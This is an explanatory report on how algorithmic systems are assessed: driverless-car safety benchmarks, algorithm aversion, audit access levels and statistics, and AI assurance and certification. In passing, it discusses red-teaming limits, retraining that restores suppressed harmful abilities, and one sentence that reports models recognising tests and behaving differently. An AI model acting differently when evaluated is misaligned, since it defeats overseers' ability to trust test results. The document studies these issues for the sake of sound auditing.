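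A regulator needs the crash rate to decide whether driverless taxis should operate at all. On city streets the evidence strongly favours them, and a citywide ban would probably lead to more injuries. The regulator also needs the construction incidents to decide where the cars may go and what Waymo must repair, because an injury count would not reveal the hazard until a car hit a worker. When three cars with the same software drive through a line of cones after an earlier repair, the regulator has reason to expect more such incidents, whereas one person doing so tells the police little about other drivers.

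Because of the ban, some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead, and nobody yet has the data to say which is more dangerous. Human drivers also stray into roadworks, so a regulator that applied the average-human test strictly would have had to compare how often each does so before acting. California chose not to wait, which is easier to defend for a restriction on one type of road than for a ban on the whole service.

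### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Waymo's benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. British law sets a higher standard. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. Vehicles could meet the first aim but undermine the second. If they crashed half as often per mile but led people to travel three times as far, the total number of crashes would rise.

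The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the statement takes effect. It published a draft in June 2026, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) recounts the long argument that led to this wording. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer than average overall. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Some respondents to a later consultation thought "careful and competent" too modest for a machine that never tires. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that seeking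 one would delay the safety benefits.

Even once a standard is chosen, crash statistics cannot easily show whether a vehicle meets it. Waymo compares its cars in simulations with an imaginary driver who is sober and watching the road, but it cannot calculate how often such drivers crash in real life, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Comparing Waymo with people in newer cars is a partial substitute. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, injury claims were 90% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for recent models driven by people, and 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall.

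Britain instead proposes to test how self-driving vehicles behave. Its draft principles cover controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Others apply only to machines, such as staying within the area where the vehicle is authorised to operate. British agencies have already adapted the framework driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on drivers good enough to train as examiners.

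The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers in these tests, they will be as safe as such drivers on the road. That inference is sound for people, because someone who handles twenty varied hazards well will probably handle the twenty-first. It is weaker for machines, because a system can solve three versions of a task and fail the fourth, as *Humanity's First Exam* found with general AI models. An examiner therefore learns less from watching a car pass one set of roadworks correctly than from watching a human candidate do so. Examiners would need to test many variations of each hazard, including different cones, lighting and lane layouts.

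Monitoring on the road could catch what the tests miss, and the Act requires the government to assess authorised vehicles' performance every year. According to PACTS (2024), a British road-safety charity, the government also planned a fairness principle to prevent the vehicles from adversely affecting vulnerable road users. Such a principle would address harm to new victims, which an average can hide.

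### Do people forgive machines less?

A system can pass every technical test and still lose public consent after one bad incident. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported a series of experiments on "algorithm aversion". Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

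In 2018 the same researchers narrowed the finding by showing that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from other people, though their participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail. Together the studies suggest that people lose confidence in machines quickly once they see a mistake, rather than distrusting them from the start. The studies also fit the evidence that reviewers defer to machines too much, since a reviewer often cannot tell that a mistake has occurred.

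Errors in driving are more serious than errors in forecasting for a small bonus. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people they surveyed in China would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars already exceed that standard for injury crashes, with about one-sixth of the human rate. The company still faces opposition. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests after Waymo's cars killed animals in San Francisco, and a city supervisor's call to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate there.

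Some officials and scholars think the public is being inconsistent. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Sunstein, in *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*, compares most fears of algorithms to a fear of spiders.

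But some extra caution is reasonable, because one machine's mistake is evidence about every copy of it. If one driverless car ignores a cone, others in the fleet may do the same. The caution becomes unreasonable when it continues after the fault is proven to be fixed, or when it keeps people using a more dangerous alternative. In British workshops on the subject, people accepted the "careful and competent" standard more readily once they understood that it was stricter than average, so a clear standard may reduce some of the distrust.

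### Four possible tests

A regulator could require a system to match the average human, a competent human or the best available system, or it could set a limit on particular types of error.

| Test | What the developer must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Fewer or less serious errors than the people who do the task now | Hides new victims and avoidable errors |
| Competent human | Performance at least as good as an attentive, skilled person's | Hard to measure, since records mix good and bad performers |
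| Best available system | Performance close to that of the leading system | Needs comparable data, and may favour one supplier |
| Ceiling on specified errors | A rate below a fixed limit for each named error or affected group | Misses errors that nobody thought to name |

The average-human test allows earlier deployment. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which modelled the release of driverless cars and found that deploying slightly better-than-human cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That conclusion is less persuasive once an excellent system exists. If one company's cars cut injuries by 80%, a rival's cars that cut them by 20% would still pass the test, but their passengers would be safer in the first company's cars.

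A best-available test would deal with that, provided the better company could serve everyone. If that company could not, excluding the weaker one would leave some passengers with human drivers. The test would also push buyers towards a single system, whose faults would affect everyone at once. No regulator could currently use public data to apply the test to American driverless taxis, because only Waymo discloses its mileage.

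A ceiling would let a regulator act on the construction closures without deciding whether driverless cars are safer overall. The regulator cannot sensibly demand zero errors, because no amount of testing can prove that a car never fails. If a car passes 300 closures in a row, the regulator can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of closures. To show a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 passes in a row. These figures hold only if the test closures resemble those the car will meet later and the developer does not change the software in the meantime.

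These tests work best together. The benefits program would pass the average-human test. It would fail the competent-human test if an attentive caseworker would notice two paydays in one month, and it would fail a ceiling of, say, 10% on wrong decisions in any group of claimants. But an office could apply that ceiling only if someone had thought to group claimants by how often they get paid.

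## How is an algorithm audited, and what can an audit miss?

The question an auditor is asked at the start largely determines whether anyone thinks to group benefits claimants by how often they get paid. If the question is whether the program works correctly, the auditor may check its sums and pass it, because it does exactly what its rules say. The auditor has to work out what groups there are when asked whether the program wrongly refuses more than 10% of any group of claimants.

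### Fixing the claim and mapping the system

An audit needs a claim to test, a decision about which parts of the system to examine, and criteria for judging whether the claim holds. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must maintain a required accuracy on pictures with a specified amount of noise. An auditor can test this claim by adding that much noise to some test pictures and measuring the classifier's accuracy, but could not test a claim that the classifier is simply "robust".

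Audit criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or a company's own principles. In *Algorithm Auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), two of whom founded a company that sells such audits, group the criteria into four areas: performance and robustness, bias, explainability (whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions) and privacy (including whether an outsider could extract personal data from it). They warn that improving a system in one area can make it worse in another, as when a correction for bias lowers accuracy. The criteria therefore have to limit how much accuracy the owner may give up, or the auditor will end up deciding.

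Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, give the best-known description of the whole process in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They wrote it for a company's own audit team to use before a product launches. Their framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with two imaginary products, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

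During scoping, the auditors ask what the software is for, whom it could harm and how badly, and what happened with similar products elsewhere. They hardly examine the software itself at this stage. If the photo booth fails, a customer is annoyed or left out. If the screening tool misses a case, a child may be injured or killed, and a false alarm may break up a family that could have recovered. Raji and colleagues want people from affected groups to take part, because developers often fail to notice their own assumptions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends asking these questions separately for each use, so a language model that writes hospital notes and helps assess borrowers would need two audits.

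Mapping means finding out how the system fits together and who is responsible for each part. The auditors interview engineers and managers, and start a list of ways the product could fail, which they later use to decide what to test first. Interviews can reveal decisions that each seemed sensible but together cause a failure. In the benefits office, one team might have chosen to record wages by payday and another to assess income by calendar month. An auditor who connected the two and asked about people paid every four weeks would find the fault without running a test.

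In artifact collection, auditors gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as a description of the training data and a record of how well the model works for different groups. Some of these are often missing, and the auditors may have to make the developers write them. The auditors also use the documents to decide what to test. In the photo-booth example, about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors have a reason to test the booth on older customers.

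### Getting access

A company's own auditors can usually see whatever they need. Outside auditors see what the company or the law allows, and according to Brundage and colleagues, developers still largely decide what outsiders can see of the most capable general models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

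| Access | What the auditor can use | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions of the auditor's choice and the system's answers | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs on the chosen inputs | Why it fails, and whether other failures remain |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of the model's workings |
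| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | Hidden abilities, and inputs that no person would think to try | What the developer knew, and how customers use the system |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from, and what the developer did about it | How the finished system behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |

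Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because a system has too many possible inputs to test. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. Some of the resulting inputs look like gibberish that a person guessing at weaknesses would almost certainly never type. The auditor can also retrain the model to check for harmful abilities that may remain after developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests. Retraining on a few examples can bring these abilities back.

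White-box access could, in principle, also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could check whether it contains any information about the user's politics, without which the model would have no basis for pandering. The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had yet scaled up a thorough analysis of this kind.

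*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which often provides the clearest evidence. When an auditor asks a question and gets a bad answer, the answer certainly came from that system. The training data is less conclusive, since developers can train very different models on the same data. But the paper accepts that queries cannot show what developers intended or whether they took proper care. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when ranking posts. It took until 2019 for the company's own data scientists to find that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with the company's documents could have read the weighting, which would have been hard for an outsider to work out by watching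 the feed.

Both papers argue for more than black-box access when the stakes justify it, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. Queries, decision records and the written rules would probably reveal most of what matters about a benefits program. If a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the auditor has to look for a hidden ability, and failing to find one through queries alone is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

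When a system makes decisions about people, what an audit can find also depends on whether the auditor knows the outcomes. Koshiyama and colleagues treat access to outcomes as a separate step in their scale of seven access levels. An auditor who sees only a lender's applications and decisions can compare how often it rejects men and women, but needs to know which borrowers repaid to compare how often it was wrong about each. At the lowest level, the auditor cannot use the system at all and works from checklists, which Koshiyama and colleagues consider suitable only for low-risk uses.

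Koshiyama and colleagues think that full access suits in-house auditors best, because outsiders would need agreements covering secrecy and intellectual property. Casper and colleagues answer this kind of concern with precedents from other fields, where financial auditors sign confidentiality terms and nuclear inspectors work on site. Outside auditors of AI could likewise work in a secure room on the developer's premises, or they could run their tests through a remote connection that does not let them copy the model.

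Sometimes no single company has all the evidence an auditor needs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a business that deploys another company's model typically has the logs, the instructions it gave the model and a record of the model's actions, but not the training data or the model's internals. An auditor working for an employer might therefore find that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants but be unable to tell why. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in a controlled test.

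Auditors also need time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With several weeks, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes in them and run them again.

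### Choosing the tests

The paired tests that investigators used on landlords and employers also work on software. Suppose an auditor gives a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool treats both alike in 910 pairs, selects only the man in 60 and only the woman in 30. If it favoured neither sex, the 90 pairs treated differently should split roughly 45 to 45, and a split at least as lopsided as 60 to 30 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that a similar test of human recruiters would be slow, and that the recruiters could hide their preferences during it.

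Paired tests miss discrimination that works through a trait the two CVs share. For example, an applicant's neighbourhood can stand in for race. If the tool marks down applicants from certain postcodes, it will mark down both CVs in a pair equally, since both have the same address.

Decision records can reveal that kind of discrimination, because they show what happened to real people. The auditor sorts past cases into groups and compares how often the system selected people, made mistakes or had its decisions overturned on appeal. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Sorting refusals by how often claimants get paid would expose the fault in the benefits program immediately. But records often omit race or sex, and they seldom show how a rejected applicant would have performed. The auditor may then have to construct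 test cases, and the results can vary greatly depending on the method used.

An auditor can test a system without knowing the right answer by rewording or slightly altering an input. If the same payslips from a claimant arrive in a different order, the decision should not change, whatever the correct decision is under the law. This method can miss errors that a system makes consistently. Robodebt's averaging would have passed because it produced the same false debt every time.

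Experts can also try to make a system fail as a hostile user might, which is often called red-teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers weren't good enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends trying the same method on a model known to have the weakness. Suppose the method finds the weakness 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If one attack campaign then finds nothing, the odds that the weakness is present fall to a ninth of what they were. If the detection rate is the same but the false alarm rate is 85%, the odds fall by only a third. Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports how often its method succeeds on a model with a known weakness.

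None of these tests would necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because its main fault was in the rule rather than the software. Reviewing documents and interviewing staff would have been more useful, since the files already contained legal and statistical evidence against averaging.

### Reading the results

After testing, the auditor has to decide what counts as proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this decision to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, it passes unless the evidence against it is strong. The presumption matters most when there are few cases.

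Suppose a program wrongly refuses 5% of claimants overall but 3 of the 20 claimants (15%) in one small group. Even if the program treated that group like everyone else, chance would produce three or more errors about 8% of the time. The usual standard for rejecting the presumption of equal treatment requires a probability below 5%, so the program passes. If the program were instead presumed to treat the group worse, the office would have to show that it did not, and 20 cases would be too few to show that either. The same 15% error rate among 200 claimants would leave little doubt that the group was worse off.

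An audit can also find a disparity where none exists. If an auditor compares 20 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent and the program treats everybody alike. Auditors can reduce that risk by deciding in advance which groups to compare and requiring stronger evidence when there are many.

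### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember 3/n, the approximate upper limit on the complication rate, whenever somebody reports n operations without complications. For an algorithm that passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot exclude a rate that high.

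| Tests passed with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rarer a failure is, the less a clean test record does to rule it out. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would have a 0.5% chance of refusing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that complied with 0.1% would have a 59% chance of refusing them all. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

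For some systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. Butler and Finelli made this case at NASA in the 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Raji and colleagues cite an aviation standard that allows critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours of use. By the rule above, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Aircraft makers therefore also control how they design and document a system, and auditors of other high-stakes software have the same reason to examine the developer's working methods.

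The bound also assumes that every test adds fresh information. Test writers often produce many versions of one question, and a system that passes one version may be likely to pass the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each family of similar questions and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. By this approximation, 3,000 tests in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 1,580 independent tests, and the bound nearly doubles to 0.19%.

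An even bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 test claims come from people paid monthly. The benefits program handles every one correctly, and the auditor reports a failure rate below 0.1%. In use, the program wrongly refuses the 3% of claimants who are paid every four weeks, which is thirty times the reported bound. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users, and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test requests may still resemble real attacks, as intended, but passing them is little evidence about how a system performs in ordinary use.

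Testing an AI agent one step at a time has a similar weakness. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that an agent in use may get many attempts at the whole task. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence than the arithmetic implies.

### From tested topics to untested ones

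As with the British plan to test self-driving vehicles, good results on some tasks are weaker evidence about other tasks when a machine takes the test than when a person does, because the machine's errors are harder to predict. Suppose an auditor spreads 3,000 questions evenly over 30 topics, and the model answers all of them correctly. If the model will face the same mix of topics in use, the bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%. For any one topic, the auditor has only 100 questions, so the bound is 3%. For a 31st topic there is no bound, and the auditor has to rely on a belief about which abilities go together, which can mislead if it was formed by examining people.

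An audit can still bound a system's overall error rate when the errors are scattered, as long as the auditor draws test cases at random from the system's real work, because each topic then turns up about as often as it does in use. The auditor can also still make some broad inferences, such as expecting a model that has misread several pictures to have trouble with others. The risk comes when a deployer uses the system on different tasks from those it passed. The deployer can avoid this by keeping the system to the kinds of case that the auditor sampled, and testing again before adding new ones.

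### Reporting, repair and later changes

A report that says "no harmful outputs observed" leaves out most of what a reader needs. Kaur wants auditors to give the number of independent tests, the number of failures and the resulting bound on the failure rate. One of Kaur's examples is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, an older model, which reported a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what users would experience. Casper and colleagues add that a report should state what access the auditors had, since "we found no problem" is weaker evidence from an auditor who could only ask the system questions.

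In the reflection stage of Raji and colleagues' framework, the auditors compare the results with the criteria and draw up a repair plan with the engineers. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and let customers turn off the smile detector. The company building the child-abuse tool might have to pause or cancel it. The engineers will want to know how close to equal the error rates for different groups must be, and it's better to settle that before anyone sees the results. Raji and colleagues also warn that internal auditors' work can turn into reputation management, because the auditors share an interest with the company they are examining.

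Even a good audit describes one version of a system at one time. The developer may retrain the model, and because a learned model mixes all its data together, a change meant to fix one fault can alter its behaviour elsewhere. People's circumstances may also change. If several large employers switch from monthly to four-weekly pay, the benefits program will make more mistakes even if its code stays the same. Auditors can rerun black-box tests with little effort after each update, since the tests do not depend on how the model works inside. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the old version so that others can check the original findings.

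The auditor may also have tested only part of what people encounter. A hiring tool might give men and women the same average score, but an employer who interviews only applicants scoring above 90 could end up interviewing far more of one sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. Developers often add filters to general AI models to block harmful requests or answers. An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model or the filter prevented a failure, so a clean result may not hold for a customer who uses the same model without the filter.

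Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits do not ensure accountability, because they only produce information that regulators, courts, campaigners or managers must then understand and use. A rigorous audit makes the findings harder for the audited company to dispute, but someone with the power to change or stop the system still has to act on them. The officials behind Robodebt went ahead with its pilot even though they already had such information.

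## What does algorithmic assurance add to an audit?

Most people who depend on an algorithmic system never see an audit of it, and few could judge one if they did. A council that buys a benefits program cannot easily rerun the auditor's tests, and a claimant may not know that a program made the decision. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the British government's first plan for an assurance industry, splits this difficulty into two problems, which are to evaluate the evidence about a system reliably and to communicate it at a level of detail that suits the people who need it.

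An audit supplies evidence and an assessor. Assurance adds an argument that explains why the evidence supports a claim about the system. The assessor judges that argument, and assurance also has to ensure that the user who relies on the assessor's conclusion understands it. Suppose a company advertises its program as "fair to every claimant" and an auditor reports 3,000 tests without a failure. Assurance would require somebody to explain what those tests have to do with fairness.

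*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they can go on the market.

### An assurance case for a benefits program

An assurance case sets out the argument in writing. Suppose an office wants a program to decide its 10,000 claims over the next year. The argument's top claim is that the program is fit for this work, and the office takes this to mean three sub-claims are true.

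| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The program wrongly refuses no more than 1% of claims | It made no wrong refusals in 3,000 test claims | If the test claims resemble real ones, the true rate is probably below 0.1% |
| It wrongly refuses no more than 10% of any group | It made no wrong refusals in any group by sex, age or disability | Each group had at least 100 test claims, so its true rate is probably below 3% |
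| Reviewers catch at least two-thirds of wrong refusals | They caught 80 of 100 planted errors | The office copied the planted errors from caseworkers' past mistakes, so they should be about as hard to spot as real ones |

The case also includes a doubt about how the program applies the new rules on self-employed income, because the office collected its test claims before the rules changed. The office sends self-employed claimants to caseworkers until an auditor has tested the program again.

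Suppose the program has the fault described earlier, and wrongly refuses the 3% of claimants whose employers pay them every four weeks. The office chose test claims with long files and missing documents, because those confuse caseworkers, but all of them came from people paid monthly. The auditor compared groups that officials have treated unfairly in the past, and did not compare claimants by how often they were paid. The reviewers were looking for miskeyed figures, and a refusal that cited an income above the limit looked correct to them. All three sub-claims are false, although every piece of evidence is accurate.

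The sub-claims all assume that the program will go wrong in the ways people do, so they support the top claim less independently than they appear to. Nobody questioned this assumption because it wasn't written down.

Safety engineers call a reason why an argument might fail a "defeater". An assessor can look for defeaters by asking, at each step, how the evidence could be accurate and the conclusion still false. For example, the program could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail in use if real claims differ from the test claims in something the program takes into account. To rule that out, the assessor would list every item of data the program reads and check that the test claims vary in each. This list would include pay dates, which a list of what caseworkers find difficult would have missed.

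No assessor can think of every doubt about a system. A report from Imperial College London quotes a definition of assurance as evaluating whether a system does everything it is supposed to do "and nothing it should not do". Tests can check the required behaviour fairly well, but they cannot fully rule out unwanted behaviour because the number of possible faults is unlimited. A careful office would therefore add a fourth sub-claim, that it will notice errors nobody predicted. It could support this by rechecking a random sample of refusals against payslips and counting the reasons why appeals succeed.

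### What assurance borrows from engineers and accountants

The assurance case developed from the safety case. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation in British waters submit a safety case, a written argument that its installation was safe. Operators now had to find the hazards of their own platforms and show how they controlled them, not just follow a list of rules. This approach suits algorithmic systems, whose hazards also vary and may not be on any existing list.

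A safety case fails if its writers look only for reassurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for so long. An office that trusts its program because nobody has complained could make the same mistake.

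The idea of telling users how much work supports a conclusion comes from accountancy. To give "reasonable assurance", accountants gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fairly presented. "Limited assurance" takes less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd figures, and the accountants say only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. For the benefits program, an assessor might give limited assurance after interviewing staff and reading a summary of the tests. Reasonable assurance would mean examining the test claims and rerunning many of them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) suggests that reports on AI systems state which level applies. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, for frontier developers.

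Lam and colleagues also borrow a test for the criteria from the international standard for assurance outside financial reporting, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The program is fair" fails this test. A limit of 10% on wrong refusals in any group is understandable, but it is incomplete until someone names the groups.

The comparison with accountancy fails mainly because accountants have settled rules. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, report that after the United States adopted common accounting principles in 1973, the securities regulator made them compulsory for listed companies in less than 18 months. Two competent accountants who apply such rules to the same books should reach similar profit figures, whereas competent assessors may disagree about whether an AI system passes because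 people are still writing the criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. Some questions may never have a settled rule, such as whether a particular decision was fair in its context, which UK government guidance says calls for individual judgement.

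Users of a financial audit also know what its outcome means. Lam and colleagues point out that financial auditors choose among four defined opinions, including one for when they cannot reach a view, and that AI auditing has no established equivalent.

Accountants disregard misstatements too small to affect anyone's decisions, a principle called materiality that does not carry over well to algorithms. Compact's *In algorithms we trust*, an article for auditors, suggests applying it according to how serious an algorithm's effects are and how many people they reach. But wrong refusals do not add up the way financial misstatements do. A missing pound is worth the same in any account, while a small total of wrong refusals may consist of everyone in one group.

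### Checking the product, the organisation or the assessor

Proposals for AI assurance differ in what they check. Falco and colleagues concentrate on the product, and want developers of systems that could endanger people to assess the risks before release, including risks to groups the developers might overlook. Once released, the system would keep an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a failure. It would also have to follow the rules of each place and industry in which it operates. Independent auditors would check all this against pass-or-fail rules.

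Falco and colleagues expect insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce these audits. Insurers are particularly interested in the audit trail because they need to know who caused an accident. If a garage disturbs a self-driving car's sensors while repairing a flat tyre, for example, a later crash might be the garage's fault rather than the carmaker's. An insurer could refuse to cover a fleet of such cars unless the operator kept adequate records.

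The best-known frameworks check how an organisation is managed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on four activities: assigning responsibility for risk, working out where and how a system will be used, measuring the risks, and acting on them. Measuring includes testing the product, but NIST sets no pass mark and does not certify anyone. Many of the assurance practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed use the framework for guidance, although it is not a formal standard.

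Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. According to the think tank CEPA, the standard was published in December 2023 and requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies hired by the companies, not ISO, carry out the inspections.

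A certificate under this standard covers a management system, whereas the EU's conformity assessment concerns a particular product. For example, the certificate that the Danish company Auditdata (2026) received in April covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. It is not a test result for any of Auditdata's products, and it states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products".

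A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what a body must do to audit and certify organisations against 42001 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says that, because the market is new, the standard specifies the competence certifiers' staff need. National accreditation bodies decide whether a certifier is competent and impartial. The British one, UKAS, accredited the certifier BSI for this work in January 2026, and BSI has since gained American accreditation too. So when a British company shows a customer its BSI certificate, the customer is relying on BSI's view of the company and UKAS's view of BSI, and neither body has to have tested the product.

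The British government first tried to develop the whole assurance field, but now concentrates on the assessors. The 2021 roadmap covered both products and organisations. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation placed assurance methods on a spectrum from impact assessment, for risks that are hard to define, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets a precise requirement. It gave the highest priority to standards for management systems and for measuring risk and performance.

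The UK government's plan of September 2025 covers the people and firms that provide third-party assurance, but not the certification of AI products. Officials considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. They chose to begin with individuals. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and when experts still disagree about the best method, people may take a certificate as a sign of consensus that does not exist. Accrediting firms would achieve little for now because there are few standards to accredit them against.

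In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to carry out the plan. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assessors need, and a study of the information they need from clients. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

### Uptake and quality

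The UK government estimates that the British assurance market added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employs 12,500 people. It expects the market to grow nearly nineteenfold, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. In BCS's announcement of the consortium, a director of the trade association techUK spoke of sixfold growth over the next decade. The size of the present market also depends on which companies are counted, since the government's plan gives figures of both 161 assurance firms and the 524 companies mentioned earlier. Third-party assessors make up a fairly small part of the total.

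Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is harder to measure. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives certificate counts for sixteen management standards, including 96,709 for information security, but not for this one. The training company NovelVista reports about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026. This figure is only a rough indication, because NovelVista attributes it to unnamed industry compilations and notes that ISO keeps no official total.

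Buyers have little to help them tell good assurance from bad. In its plan, the UK government describes the quality of the assurance on sale as unclear. It found that existing certificates for assessors are hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. Lam and colleagues, who all work for a company that sells AI audits, warn that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients.

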